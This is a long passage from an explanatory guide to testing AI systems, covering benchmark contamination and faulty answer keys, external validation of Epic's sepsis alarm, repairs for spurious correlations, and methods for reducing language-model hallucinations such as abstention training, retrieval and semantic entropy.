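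In the original AA-Omniscience results, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered about 49 of every 100 questions wrongly, ten times the share of ChatGPT answers in which OpenAI found a major error.

| Measurement in 2025 | Questions | Search | Marker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 | Hard facts from specialist fields | No | A model | About 49% of questions answered wrongly |
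| OpenAI, GPT-5 with reasoning | Typical ChatGPT requests | Yes | A model | 4.8% of answers with a major factual error |
| EBU and BBC, four assistants | Current news | Yes | Journalists | 20% of answers with major accuracy problems |

These figures are compatible. Many ordinary requests are easy or need few facts, and a model can look up much of the rest. News changes daily, so relying on an old source is risky, and the free assistants in the EBU study may have used weaker models than the reasoning version of GPT-5. The threshold for a "major" error also differs. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, so the differences between the rows are now more useful than the percentages themselves.

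A model's error rate on long answers depends on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. If each answer contains 20 factual claims, and each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a developer could report that 1% of claims are wrong or that about 18% of answers contain at least one error. The rate per answer is more useful to someone who will rely on the whole answer, and the rate per claim is more useful to an editor who has to check every claim.

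### How a test can mislead

A model can do well on a test because its training data included the questions and answers. The usual sign is a higher score on published questions than on secret ones of similar difficulty. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of their original questions. When Artificial Analysis compared public and private questions at the launch of version 1.1, the 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public ones. This is good evidence against widespread training on the public questions, although an average could hide a problem with one model.

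The official answers may also be wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong official answer, and in 61 cases the models' shared answer was right. An official answer therefore needs checking when models from competing companies agree on a different one, but their agreement doesn't prove it wrong, because models can share a misconception.

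Sixty-three questions are only 1.2% of the total, which hardly matters if a model gets 30% wrong. But if it gets 3% wrong, mistakes in the official answers could account for more than a third of its apparent errors. A model that has memorised those wrong answers from a leaked copy would score higher than one that knows the right ones.

A lenient automatic marker makes every model look better. If it misses one error in five, a model that gives 15 wrong answers per 100 questions appears to give 12. People can detect this by marking a random sample of answers themselves, without seeing the machine's marks. The sample should include answers the machine accepted, because the errors it missed are among them. In AA-Omniscience, marking an answer "partially correct" instead of "incorrect" removes the penalty and lowers the hallucination rate, even if the answer would have misled a user.

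The most common problem for a buyer is that a benchmark's questions differ from those its staff or customers will ask. AA-Omniscience is in English and draws heavily on sources from English-speaking countries, so it shows little about how a model handles Polish tax law. Rankings also change between subjects. In the original results, Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable model on law, GPT-5.1 on business and Grok 4 on health. A hospital that bought the overall winner would not have got the most reliable model for health questions.

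A buyer can estimate how often a product is wrong by collecting real questions, removing personal details, running them through the complete product with the search tools and settings that staff will use, and having someone who knows the field mark the answers. A few hundred questions are enough to identify a bad product but too few to tell which of two good ones is more accurate. If 12 of 300 answers are wrong, the measured error rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 7%.

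## Testing and repairing a predictive system

A model that reads lung scans can score well on images from the original hospitals whether it relies on the shadow in the lung or a mark in the corner. A buyer needs several tests to find out which it uses, and their order matters because a mistake in an early test can make later results meaningless. This section illustrates most of the steps with an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals had installed before outside researchers reported that it worked poorly.

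### Naming the decision

The tester should first write down who will act on the score, what they will do and when, and what would later show that they were right. With a sepsis alarm, a nurse or doctor examines a patient nobody yet suspects of having sepsis, early enough for treatment to help.

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers identified past cases from hospital bills and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. But hospitals bill in different ways, and clinicians miss cases. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, so its predictions are of little use to doctors who have already recognised it.

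This step fails when the outcome in the training data does not match the purpose of the decision. The algorithm that ranked patients by cost instead of illness had this fault. Later tests will not expose the mismatch if they use the same wrong outcome.

### Splitting the data by time and place

Developers often hold back a random fifth of their cases for testing. A random split puts the same months, machines and sometimes patients in both the training and test sets, so a model can score better by using anything the two sets share. Users will apply the model to later cases, often in other places, so the test cases should also be later and from elsewhere. When Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, considered Epic's revised sepsis model, it trained a local version on about 250,000 hospital visits from early 2023. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues then tested that version on 198,494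 visits from March to August 2024 (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). A model that scores much better on a random split than on later cases probably depends on something that is already changing.

The test data must also not be used to choose the model. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome they wanted to predict. If that many models guessed at random on 100 yes-or-no cases, the best would get about 70 right by chance. The researchers therefore picked the best model using one part of the data and scored it on another. They also set aside half of the families for a final check that they have not yet run.

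### Looking for leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model benefits from information it would not have when making a real prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found it in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. They also keep a running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which at its latest count in May 2024 included 648 papers in 30 fields.

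Some leaks happen because the test cases influence the training. Suppose a developer searches 10,000 meaningless features for those that best match illness in 100 patients, then sets aside 30 of those patients for testing. The chosen features will seem to work on the 30 because the developer used their data to choose the features. Other leaks come from an input that the model should not have, such as an antibiotic order, which indicates that a doctor already suspects an infection. Epic's first model used antibiotics as an input. A leak can also come from testing on the wrong cases. If a developer trains a model on records up to 2020 and tests it on records from 2015, the model has learned from data recorded after the cases it is predicting, which won't be available in real use.

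The share of papers with leakage varies widely between the reviews on the list. Reviewers found it in 156 of 171 papers in law, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and 11 of 58 in software engineering. These figures can't be generalized to science as a whole, because researchers may be more likely to review a field they already distrust. But most fields have had no such review, and AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the list's total is a vast underestimate.

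Kapoor and Narayanan examined predictions of civil war in detail. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old method that combines weighted inputs into a probability. All four had leaks. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two others had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, none of the complex models performed substantively better than logistic regression.

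Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, so a buyer is unlikely to find similar ones by reading a brochure. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that developers fill in a "model info sheet" explaining why each possible leak is absent. A developer can still fill it in wrongly, and checking it requires the code and data. A buyer who has neither can at least ask when staff record each input, because any input they usually record after the decision is a leak. A near-perfect score on a hard problem, or a single input that accounts for most of the accuracy, is also a reason to investigate further.

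### Comparing with a simple baseline

The civil-war papers at least compared their models with something simpler. Without such a comparison, a buyer cannot tell whether a complicated product is worth its cost. The best-known such comparison is the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well anyone could predict what happens in people's lives.

The organisers used a study that had followed thousands of American children since their birth around the year 2000. It contained almost 13,000 variables on about 4,000 families, from interviews with parents, children and teachers to vocabulary tests and observations of the home. Participants received the data from birth to age nine and had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

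- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- the household's material hardship, such as being unable to afford food
- whether the household had been evicted
- whether a parent had been laid off
- whether a parent had taken part in job training

All the teams trained their models on data from the same families, and the organisers scored the predictions on other families whose outcomes the teams could not see. This made it hard to blame a poor result on one team's lack of skill. Altogether 457 researchers took part, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

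The organisers measured accuracy with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who predicts the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (model's squared errors) / (squared errors from predicting the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no more accurate than always predicting the average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and close to 0 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average.

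Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that the best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple benchmark, a regression on four variables picked by an expert. The errors depended much more on the family than on the technique, and nearly all the entries made poor predictions for the same children. Matthew Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that he had expected far better predictions and must have thought machine learning was "somehow magic". He also said that it was basically impossible to understand how the model that won for three of the outcomes worked. A buyer who paid for that more complex model would have gained almost no accuracy over the benchmark.

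Six outcomes might have been unlucky choices, so Cantrell and colleagues tried 484 from the same study. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model was no better than predicting the average. They also compared each selected model with a regression on a single variable picked by an algorithm. The median gain in R² over this crude baseline was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was 0.06.

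Some outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.53 for household income and 0.62 for the child's measured height. For height, a baseline that used only the child's sex reached 0.33, but adding the child's height percentile at age nine raised it to 0.62, the same as the complex models. A large gain over a baseline may only mean that it was too weak, so a buyer should ask someone who knows the subject to suggest a few inputs for the baseline.

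### Why some lives are hard to predict

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split a model's expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here X is all the data the model has about a person, Y is the outcome and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right measures how much people's outcomes differ from those of others who look identical in the data. The second measures how far the model's predictions are from the true average outcome of each group of identical-looking people. Suppose two children gave the same answers to every question, and their later grades averaged 2.0 and 3.0. The best possible prediction for both is 2.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A model that predicts 2.7 has an average squared error of 0.29, and a better algorithm could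 remove only the extra 0.04.

To find out what the data missed, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families. One girl's father had died after the last survey the models could use, and her mother had become depressed. During the term when the study recorded his grades, one boy did his online schooling in the basement, where he played video games. His average was 1.75, compared with a predicted 3.15, and his grades recovered after his mother made him work upstairs. Another child did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school when her mother could not.

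Recording more variables might capture the neighbour, but a model would then have more combinations to learn from the same number of families. Data recorded at age nine could not have included a later death. This is a good explanation of why the Challenge went badly, although 40 interviews cannot show how much of the error came from each source. Families looking back may also find causes for results that were partly due to chance.

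The low scores may not carry over to other data or methods. Government registers in the Netherlands and the Nordic countries cover far more people, and Cantrell and colleagues did not test newer methods, such as models pretrained on many kinds of tables. But larger datasets do not always produce better predictions. Cantrell and colleagues cite a Dutch comparison in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large register, mainly because the survey asked people whether they planned to have children. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026), the best of several algorithms used basic social and demographic facts to predict individuals' age at death and reached an R² of only 0.013. Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82.

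A weak prediction may still help an office decide whom to call first. But when accuracy is this low, anyone who wants to use the score to refuse a benefit or remove a child from their home has to justify using a prediction at all.

### Validating the model elsewhere

A model that has passed its developer's own tests still needs external validation, which is testing on data from places or times not used to build it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's original sepsis alarm on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

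Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the cut-off they studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases (67%) and raised an alarm in 6,971 stays (18%). Only about 12% of the alarms were right, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model found just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so if the aim was to catch what doctors miss, only about one alarm in 38 did so.

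Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and its onset. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored alarms that came after a clinician had intervened. Both AUCs can therefore be accurate, but the Michigan figure is closer to what a hospital needs to know.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different type of model that hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it. The original version ran silently alongside it, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version was better at every site and every cut-off. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation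 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version without local tuning at three hospitals around Boston.

| Study | Version | AUC | Cases caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | Original | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Original | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Revised, tuned | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
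| Dutta and colleagues | Revised, tuned | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Revised, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The system has improved, but at least about three-quarters of its alarms are still false, largely because sepsis is rare. The figure for cases caught also excludes people who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood-count result. Wong, Currey and colleagues left them out on Epic's advice because the early scores are unreliable. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest amounts to catching about 42% of all cases.

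The AUC also depends on what the researchers count. The score changes every 15 minutes, but all the AUCs in the table treat each hospital visit as one case. Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. They then tested whether a patient's current score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a doctor needs to know. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alarms for every true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues also found lower AUCs when they judged individual scores over the next four hours, but theirs fell only to between 0.75 and 0.86. The difference may come from local tuning or from how Tuttle and colleagues averaged their results hour by hour.

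The measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. With the definition Epic used to train the model, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is a possibility. A hospital should therefore ask for the AUC based only on scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis.

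In a failed external validation, such as Michigan's, performance falls well below the developer's figure. A wide spread in results between sites is also a warning, because the buyer's site may be at the low end. In August 2025 Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. None of these studies tested whether either version saves lives.

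### Checking subgroups

A good average can hide a group for whom the model works badly. Tuttle and colleagues applied one cut-off to everybody and found very different errors at different ages:

| Age | Sepsis rate | Cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 0.8% | 0.87 |
| 34–69 | 2.7% | 59% | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32.2% | 0.75 |

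The model missed most of the young patients with sepsis and raised a false alarm for nearly a third of the older patients without it. People over 69 made up about a quarter of the hospital stays but around 60% of the false alarms. The figure for young patients is based on only 54 sepsis cases, so the true share of cases caught in this group could plausibly be from about 24% to 49%. A subgroup check needs enough cases of the outcome in each group, not just enough people.

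Groups can also differ in how sick they are or where they are treated. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, patients went home from the emergency department after 68% of visits, and almost none of those patients had sepsis. A model can get a high AUC largely by giving such patients low scores. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89, so a ward considering the alarm should use the lower figure.

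Wong, Currey and colleagues found no sign that the revised model worked unusually well or badly for any sex, race or ethnic group, after accounting for how common sepsis was in each. But their definition counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the missed cases would count as patients without sepsis, and the audit could not detect the disparity.

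### Setting the threshold

Someone must then decide how high a score has to be before staff act. Let p be the chance that the patient has sepsis, b the benefit of acting on a true case, and h the harm of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile when p·b > (1 − p)·h, which simplifies to

p > h / (b + h)

If the benefit of catching a case is 19 times the harm of a needless examination, staff should act when the risk is above 1/20, or 5%.

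This rule needs a real probability, but an Epic score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Each hospital must use its own records to find which score corresponds to a 5% risk. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. With Emory's cut-off, Michigan would have missed many more patients.

The hospital must also have enough staff to respond to alarms. At a cut-off of 9, the model that Dutta and colleagues tested caught 82% of cases and wrongly flagged 19% of other visits. Across the group's nine hospitals, that means roughly 220 false alarms and 29 correct ones a day. If staff can't examine that many patients, the hospital must raise the cut-off, whatever the theoretical optimum, or find a first check that takes less staff time.

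Many hospitals silence repeat alarms for several hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this because it reduces interruptions, although it does not make the alarms more accurate. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC for individual predictions fell to 0.53, little better than guessing, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later, correct one. A hospital should test the whole system, including any silencing, before staff depend on it.

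### Monitoring after launch

A hospital can first run the model on live patients without showing staff the scores, as Mass General Brigham did, and compare the scores with what happens to the patients. Testing becomes harder once staff see the scores, because an alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the usual definition of sepsis, so the alarm can make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues considered this risk and found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after launch, which suggests that the effect was small at their four sites.

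The number of alarms is the simplest thing to watch. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 patient. The share of patients flagged each day by the original Epic model rose from 9% before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients by then, but total alarms still rose by 43%. Nurses at Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alarms in April 2020.

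The researchers did not measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left sicker patients, so the extra alarms may have been correct. A jump in alarms is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has failed. Detecting a loss of accuracy requires regularly comparing scores with outcomes. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week and saw no decline over almost six months, though a slower change could take longer to appear.

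People who investigate only flagged cases, as a benefits office might, should also check a random sample of the rest. Otherwise they can't estimate how many frauds the model misses. The sample has to be fairly large, because if an office checks 300 unflagged claims and finds no fraud, the true rate among unflagged claims could still be as high as about 1%. The office also needs to decide in advance who can switch the model off, and at what error rate.

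### Repairing a model

Suppose the tests reveal a false pattern, such as the hospital's mark in the earlier example. The table shows how many of the 200 patients a model would get wrong by using the mark or the shadow on the lung:

| Group | Patients | Errors using the mark | Errors using the shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, hospital A | 90 | 0 | 18 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Sick, hospital B | 10 | 10 | 2 |
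| Healthy, hospital B | 90 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 200 | 20 | 40 |

Ordinary training favours the mark because using it results in 20 errors instead of 40. The developer can change the data, the inputs or the definition of success.

**Collecting balanced data** means finding more sick patients at hospital B and more healthy ones at hospital A, until the mark no longer predicts illness. The developer must know that the hospital matters and have access to the rarer cases. Discarding patients from the larger groups is easier, but here it would leave only 40 of the 200 patients, 10 in each group. The mark would then be wrong for half of them and the shadow for a fifth, so training would favour the shadow. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models likewise did best at a third site when the two training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates.

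**Dropping the misleading feature** works best when it is a separate column in a table. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions a model for sheet-metal quality that relied on production speed instead of the forces on the metal. An engineer who knows that speed is irrelevant can delete that column. In images, the same information often remains elsewhere, as in the knee X-rays, where removing clues about the equipment barely helped. Sometimes staff can keep the clue out of the image. Petersen and colleagues cite a skin-cancer system influenced by surgeons' ink marks, a problem a clinic could avoid by photographing the skin before anyone draws on it.

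**Minimising the worst group's loss** changes the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all cases. Sagawa and colleagues, who created the waterbird test, proposed in 2020 to minimise the average error of whichever group does worst:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ is the model's internal numbers, g is a group, n_g is the number of training cases in that group, and ℓ is the loss, or penalty, on each case; the sum covers the cases in group g. In the table, predicting from the mark gives the wrong answer for every healthy patient at hospital A, so its worst-group error is 100%. Predicting from the shadow has a worst-group error of 20%, so the new goal selects the shadow. Accuracy at the original hospitals falls from 90% to 80%, but it rises from 50% to 80% in the region where the mark has no predictive value. The developer has to label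 every training case with its group, and a large network may memorise the few exceptions unless the developer constrains it.

**Retraining only the last layer** requires the fewest resources of the four repairs for a large neural network. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer assigns a weight to each. A network may have learned to recognise both the bird and the background but give too much weight to the background. The developer freezes the earlier layers and recalculates the final weights on a small balanced set. Only that set needs group labels, but the method cannot help if the network never learned the right feature.

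Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson compared such methods in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). One test used the waterbird photographs, in which 95% of waterbirds appear over water. The other involved identifying blond hair in pictures of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. The figures show accuracy in the worst group:

| Method | Birds | Hair colour |
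|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75% | 47% |
| Discarding cases to balance the groups | 89% | 86% |
| Minimising the worst group's loss | 91% | 89% |
| Retraining the last layer | 93% | 88% |

All three repairs recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the differences between them are small. But these tests were favourable, because researchers already knew the false pattern and had labelled the groups. *Change is Hard* (Yang et al., 2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets, including medical ones. The methods helped with some differences between groups, such as spurious correlations, but not with others, such as a group missing from the training data. A hospital should therefore validate a repaired model again, as it would a new one.

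### Patterns that nobody can see

All these repairs need either exceptions in the data or someone who can name the false pattern. If every sick patient had gone to hospital A and every healthy one to hospital B, the groups "healthy at A" and "sick at B" would be empty. The developer could not then balance them, calculate their loss or use them to retrain the last layer.

Some methods try to correct a false pattern without labels that mark the exceptions to it. They assume that the exceptions are the cases a first model gets wrong, and give those cases more weight. This can work when exceptions exist, although some of those cases may have been given the wrong answer in the training data. If the false pattern fits every training case, a model that uses it makes no mistakes on them, so the method has no cases to give more weight.

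Even with a cleverer algorithm, deciding which pattern is false requires evidence from outside the data. If every waterbird in a set of images is over water and every landbird is over land, a developer who wants to recognise birds has the same data as one who wants to recognise habitats. Any method that uses only the data will produce the same model for both, but a model that ignores the background will work for the first developer but not the second.

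Testing a model at another hospital can show whether it relies on a false pattern only if that hospital does not share the pattern. If every hospital in a country sends its sickest patients to the same kind of scanner, a model that bases its scores on the type of scanner will fail only when a hospital changes that practice. Staff there will notice the failure only if they are still comparing the scores with patients' outcomes.

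## Reducing false statements by language models

Developers must identify a false pattern before they can repair it. Some remedies for hallucinations, however, work without anyone predicting which questions the model will get wrong. Developers can train a model to decline to answer when its uncertainty is high, give it documents to work from, look for signs of uncertainty in its answers, or check the answers against a record. All four methods miss some errors, and most also lose some correct answers.

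### Training a model to say "I don't know"

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same question several times, and the training algorithm makes the attempts that scored above average more likely in future. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score −1, the algorithm favours neither over the other. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This pushes the model towards declining a question when all its attempts are either wrong or "I don't know", and mainly towards answering when some are right.

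The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and tested it on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents provided. Training with the three-way score reduced wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. Training the same model with the two-way score, which rewards accuracy alone, produced 60.3% right answers and 39.5% wrong ones. Per 100 questions, the three-way score therefore led to about 4 fewer right answers and about 20 fewer wrong ones than the two-way score.

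Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, got less favourable results in a January 2026 study. They trained two smaller models, IBM's Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 3 (4 billion), on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four possible answers plus "I don't know". A right answer always scored 1 and a wrong one −1, but the researchers varied the score for "I don't know":

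| Model | Score for "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | Before training | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| Granite | −0.5 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite | −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| Granite | 0 | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| Granite | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen | Before training | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen | −0.5 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Qwen | −0.25 | 60% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
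| Qwen | 0 | 55.7% | 27% | 16% |
| Qwen | 0.3 | 48% | 10.3% | 41% |

The scoring rule explains much of the table. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" r, answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. At r = −0.5 the threshold is 25%, which a random guess among four options already reaches, so declining never raises the expected score and both models stopped doing it. At r = 0.3 the threshold is 65%. Qwen then answered 58% of the questions and got about four-fifths of those right, but Granite declined them all.

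*KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse as an "abstention trap". Early in training, the model's attempts at many questions are all either wrong or "I don't know", so it learns to decline more and more. Once every attempt at a question is "I don't know", all the attempts score the same and the algorithm can learn nothing more from them.

At 0.3, even Qwen gave 17 fewer right answers per 100 questions than before training, along with 17 fewer wrong ones. At 0, it gave ten fewer right answers and almost as many wrong ones as before. The test had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could easily be off by several points, but not by enough to explain Granite's collapse.

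The method can also fail when a model almost never says "I don't know" before training, because the algorithm then has almost no such answers to reward. For this reason, Granite never learned to decline open-ended mathematics problems. Jha and colleagues avoided this by first training the model to imitate a set of answers in which they had replaced 30%, chosen at random, with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and right ones from 46% to 35%.

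*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) always scores "I don't know" as 0 and varies the penalty for a wrong answer, much as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help but 100 for medical diagnosis, where a model should then answer only if it is about 99% sure. This helps only if the model can tell 99% confidence from 90%. Most deployers cannot retrain a commercial model, so for them abstention is mainly something to compare across models before buying one.

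### Retrieval

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for the passages that seem most relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then uses both the question and the passages to write its answer. If the passages include the year of a judgment, the model can take it from there instead of relying on its training. Companies have marketed these systems to lawyers as a way to eliminate hallucinations, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

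Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that promise in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 legal questions that they wrote or collected. They registered the questions publicly before the test so that they could not pick ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 were about particular courts or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false assumption. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to three commercial tools and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without sources.

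| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore helped, but much less than the advertising implied. Practical Law's 17% rate is also misleadingly low, because it seldom gave a full answer. About 46% of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis.

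The errors entered at different steps:

- **The search finds the wrong document.** Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. Asked for notable opinions by a judge who never existed, Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case in which one party was called Luther.
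- **The model misreads the right document.** Westlaw reported that a court had recognised players' property rights in the game *Second Life*. The cited passage described what the defendant company had announced.
- **The answer goes beyond the document.** Westlaw described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, apparently after retrieving an old bankruptcy case.

Poor search contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis but only 20% of those from Westlaw, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. A better search engine would have helped Lexis more than Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which left more room for errors.

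The questions were deliberately hard, and the products have changed since 2024. A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), is more encouraging. It compared three specialised legal tools, ChatGPT with web search and a group of lawyers working without AI on 200 research questions from law firms. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the average of the legal tools, and all four products beat the lawyers. The legal tools scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. But neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, took part. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and Vals had a customer relationship with at least one participant.

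Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, built eight systems by pairing two search methods with four models, and tested them on 317 questions about the EU's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support, though some unsupported claims may have been true. Neither search method was always better. On data protection, 20% of GPT-5's answers contained such a claim with a keyword search and 36% with a search based on meaning. For the older GPT-4, the figures were 31% and 20%. A buyer therefore has to test the search and the model together.

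Giving a model documents can also make it answer when it should not. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, retrieval on its own raised Llama's right answers on CRAG from 40% to 49%, while wrong answers stayed at about 44%. Most of the added right answers replaced "I don't know". On MuSiQue, a harder set of questions, retrieval raised wrong answers from 65% to 73%. Abstention training greatly reduced the errors on CRAG, to 19% of answers with documents and 16% without. Documents were still useful after that training, because Llama got 57% of the questions right with them and 39% without.

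Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested how models respond when the right document is missing. The test gives a model a passage from a court opinion and asks which of several statements describes the ruling in the case it cites. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. Six models picked a false statement in 38% to 86% of those items. These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the leading models may do better, but developers of legal products that handle many documents also have a reason to use cheap models.

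### Detecting doubt

Some systems let the model answer and then estimate whether it was guessing. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The system generates several answers and groups those that imply each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. It then calculates

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

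where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. Suppose ten answers fall into three meanings, with 5, 3 and 2 answers each. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give about 2.30. The deployer chooses a cut-off above which the system declines or shows a warning.

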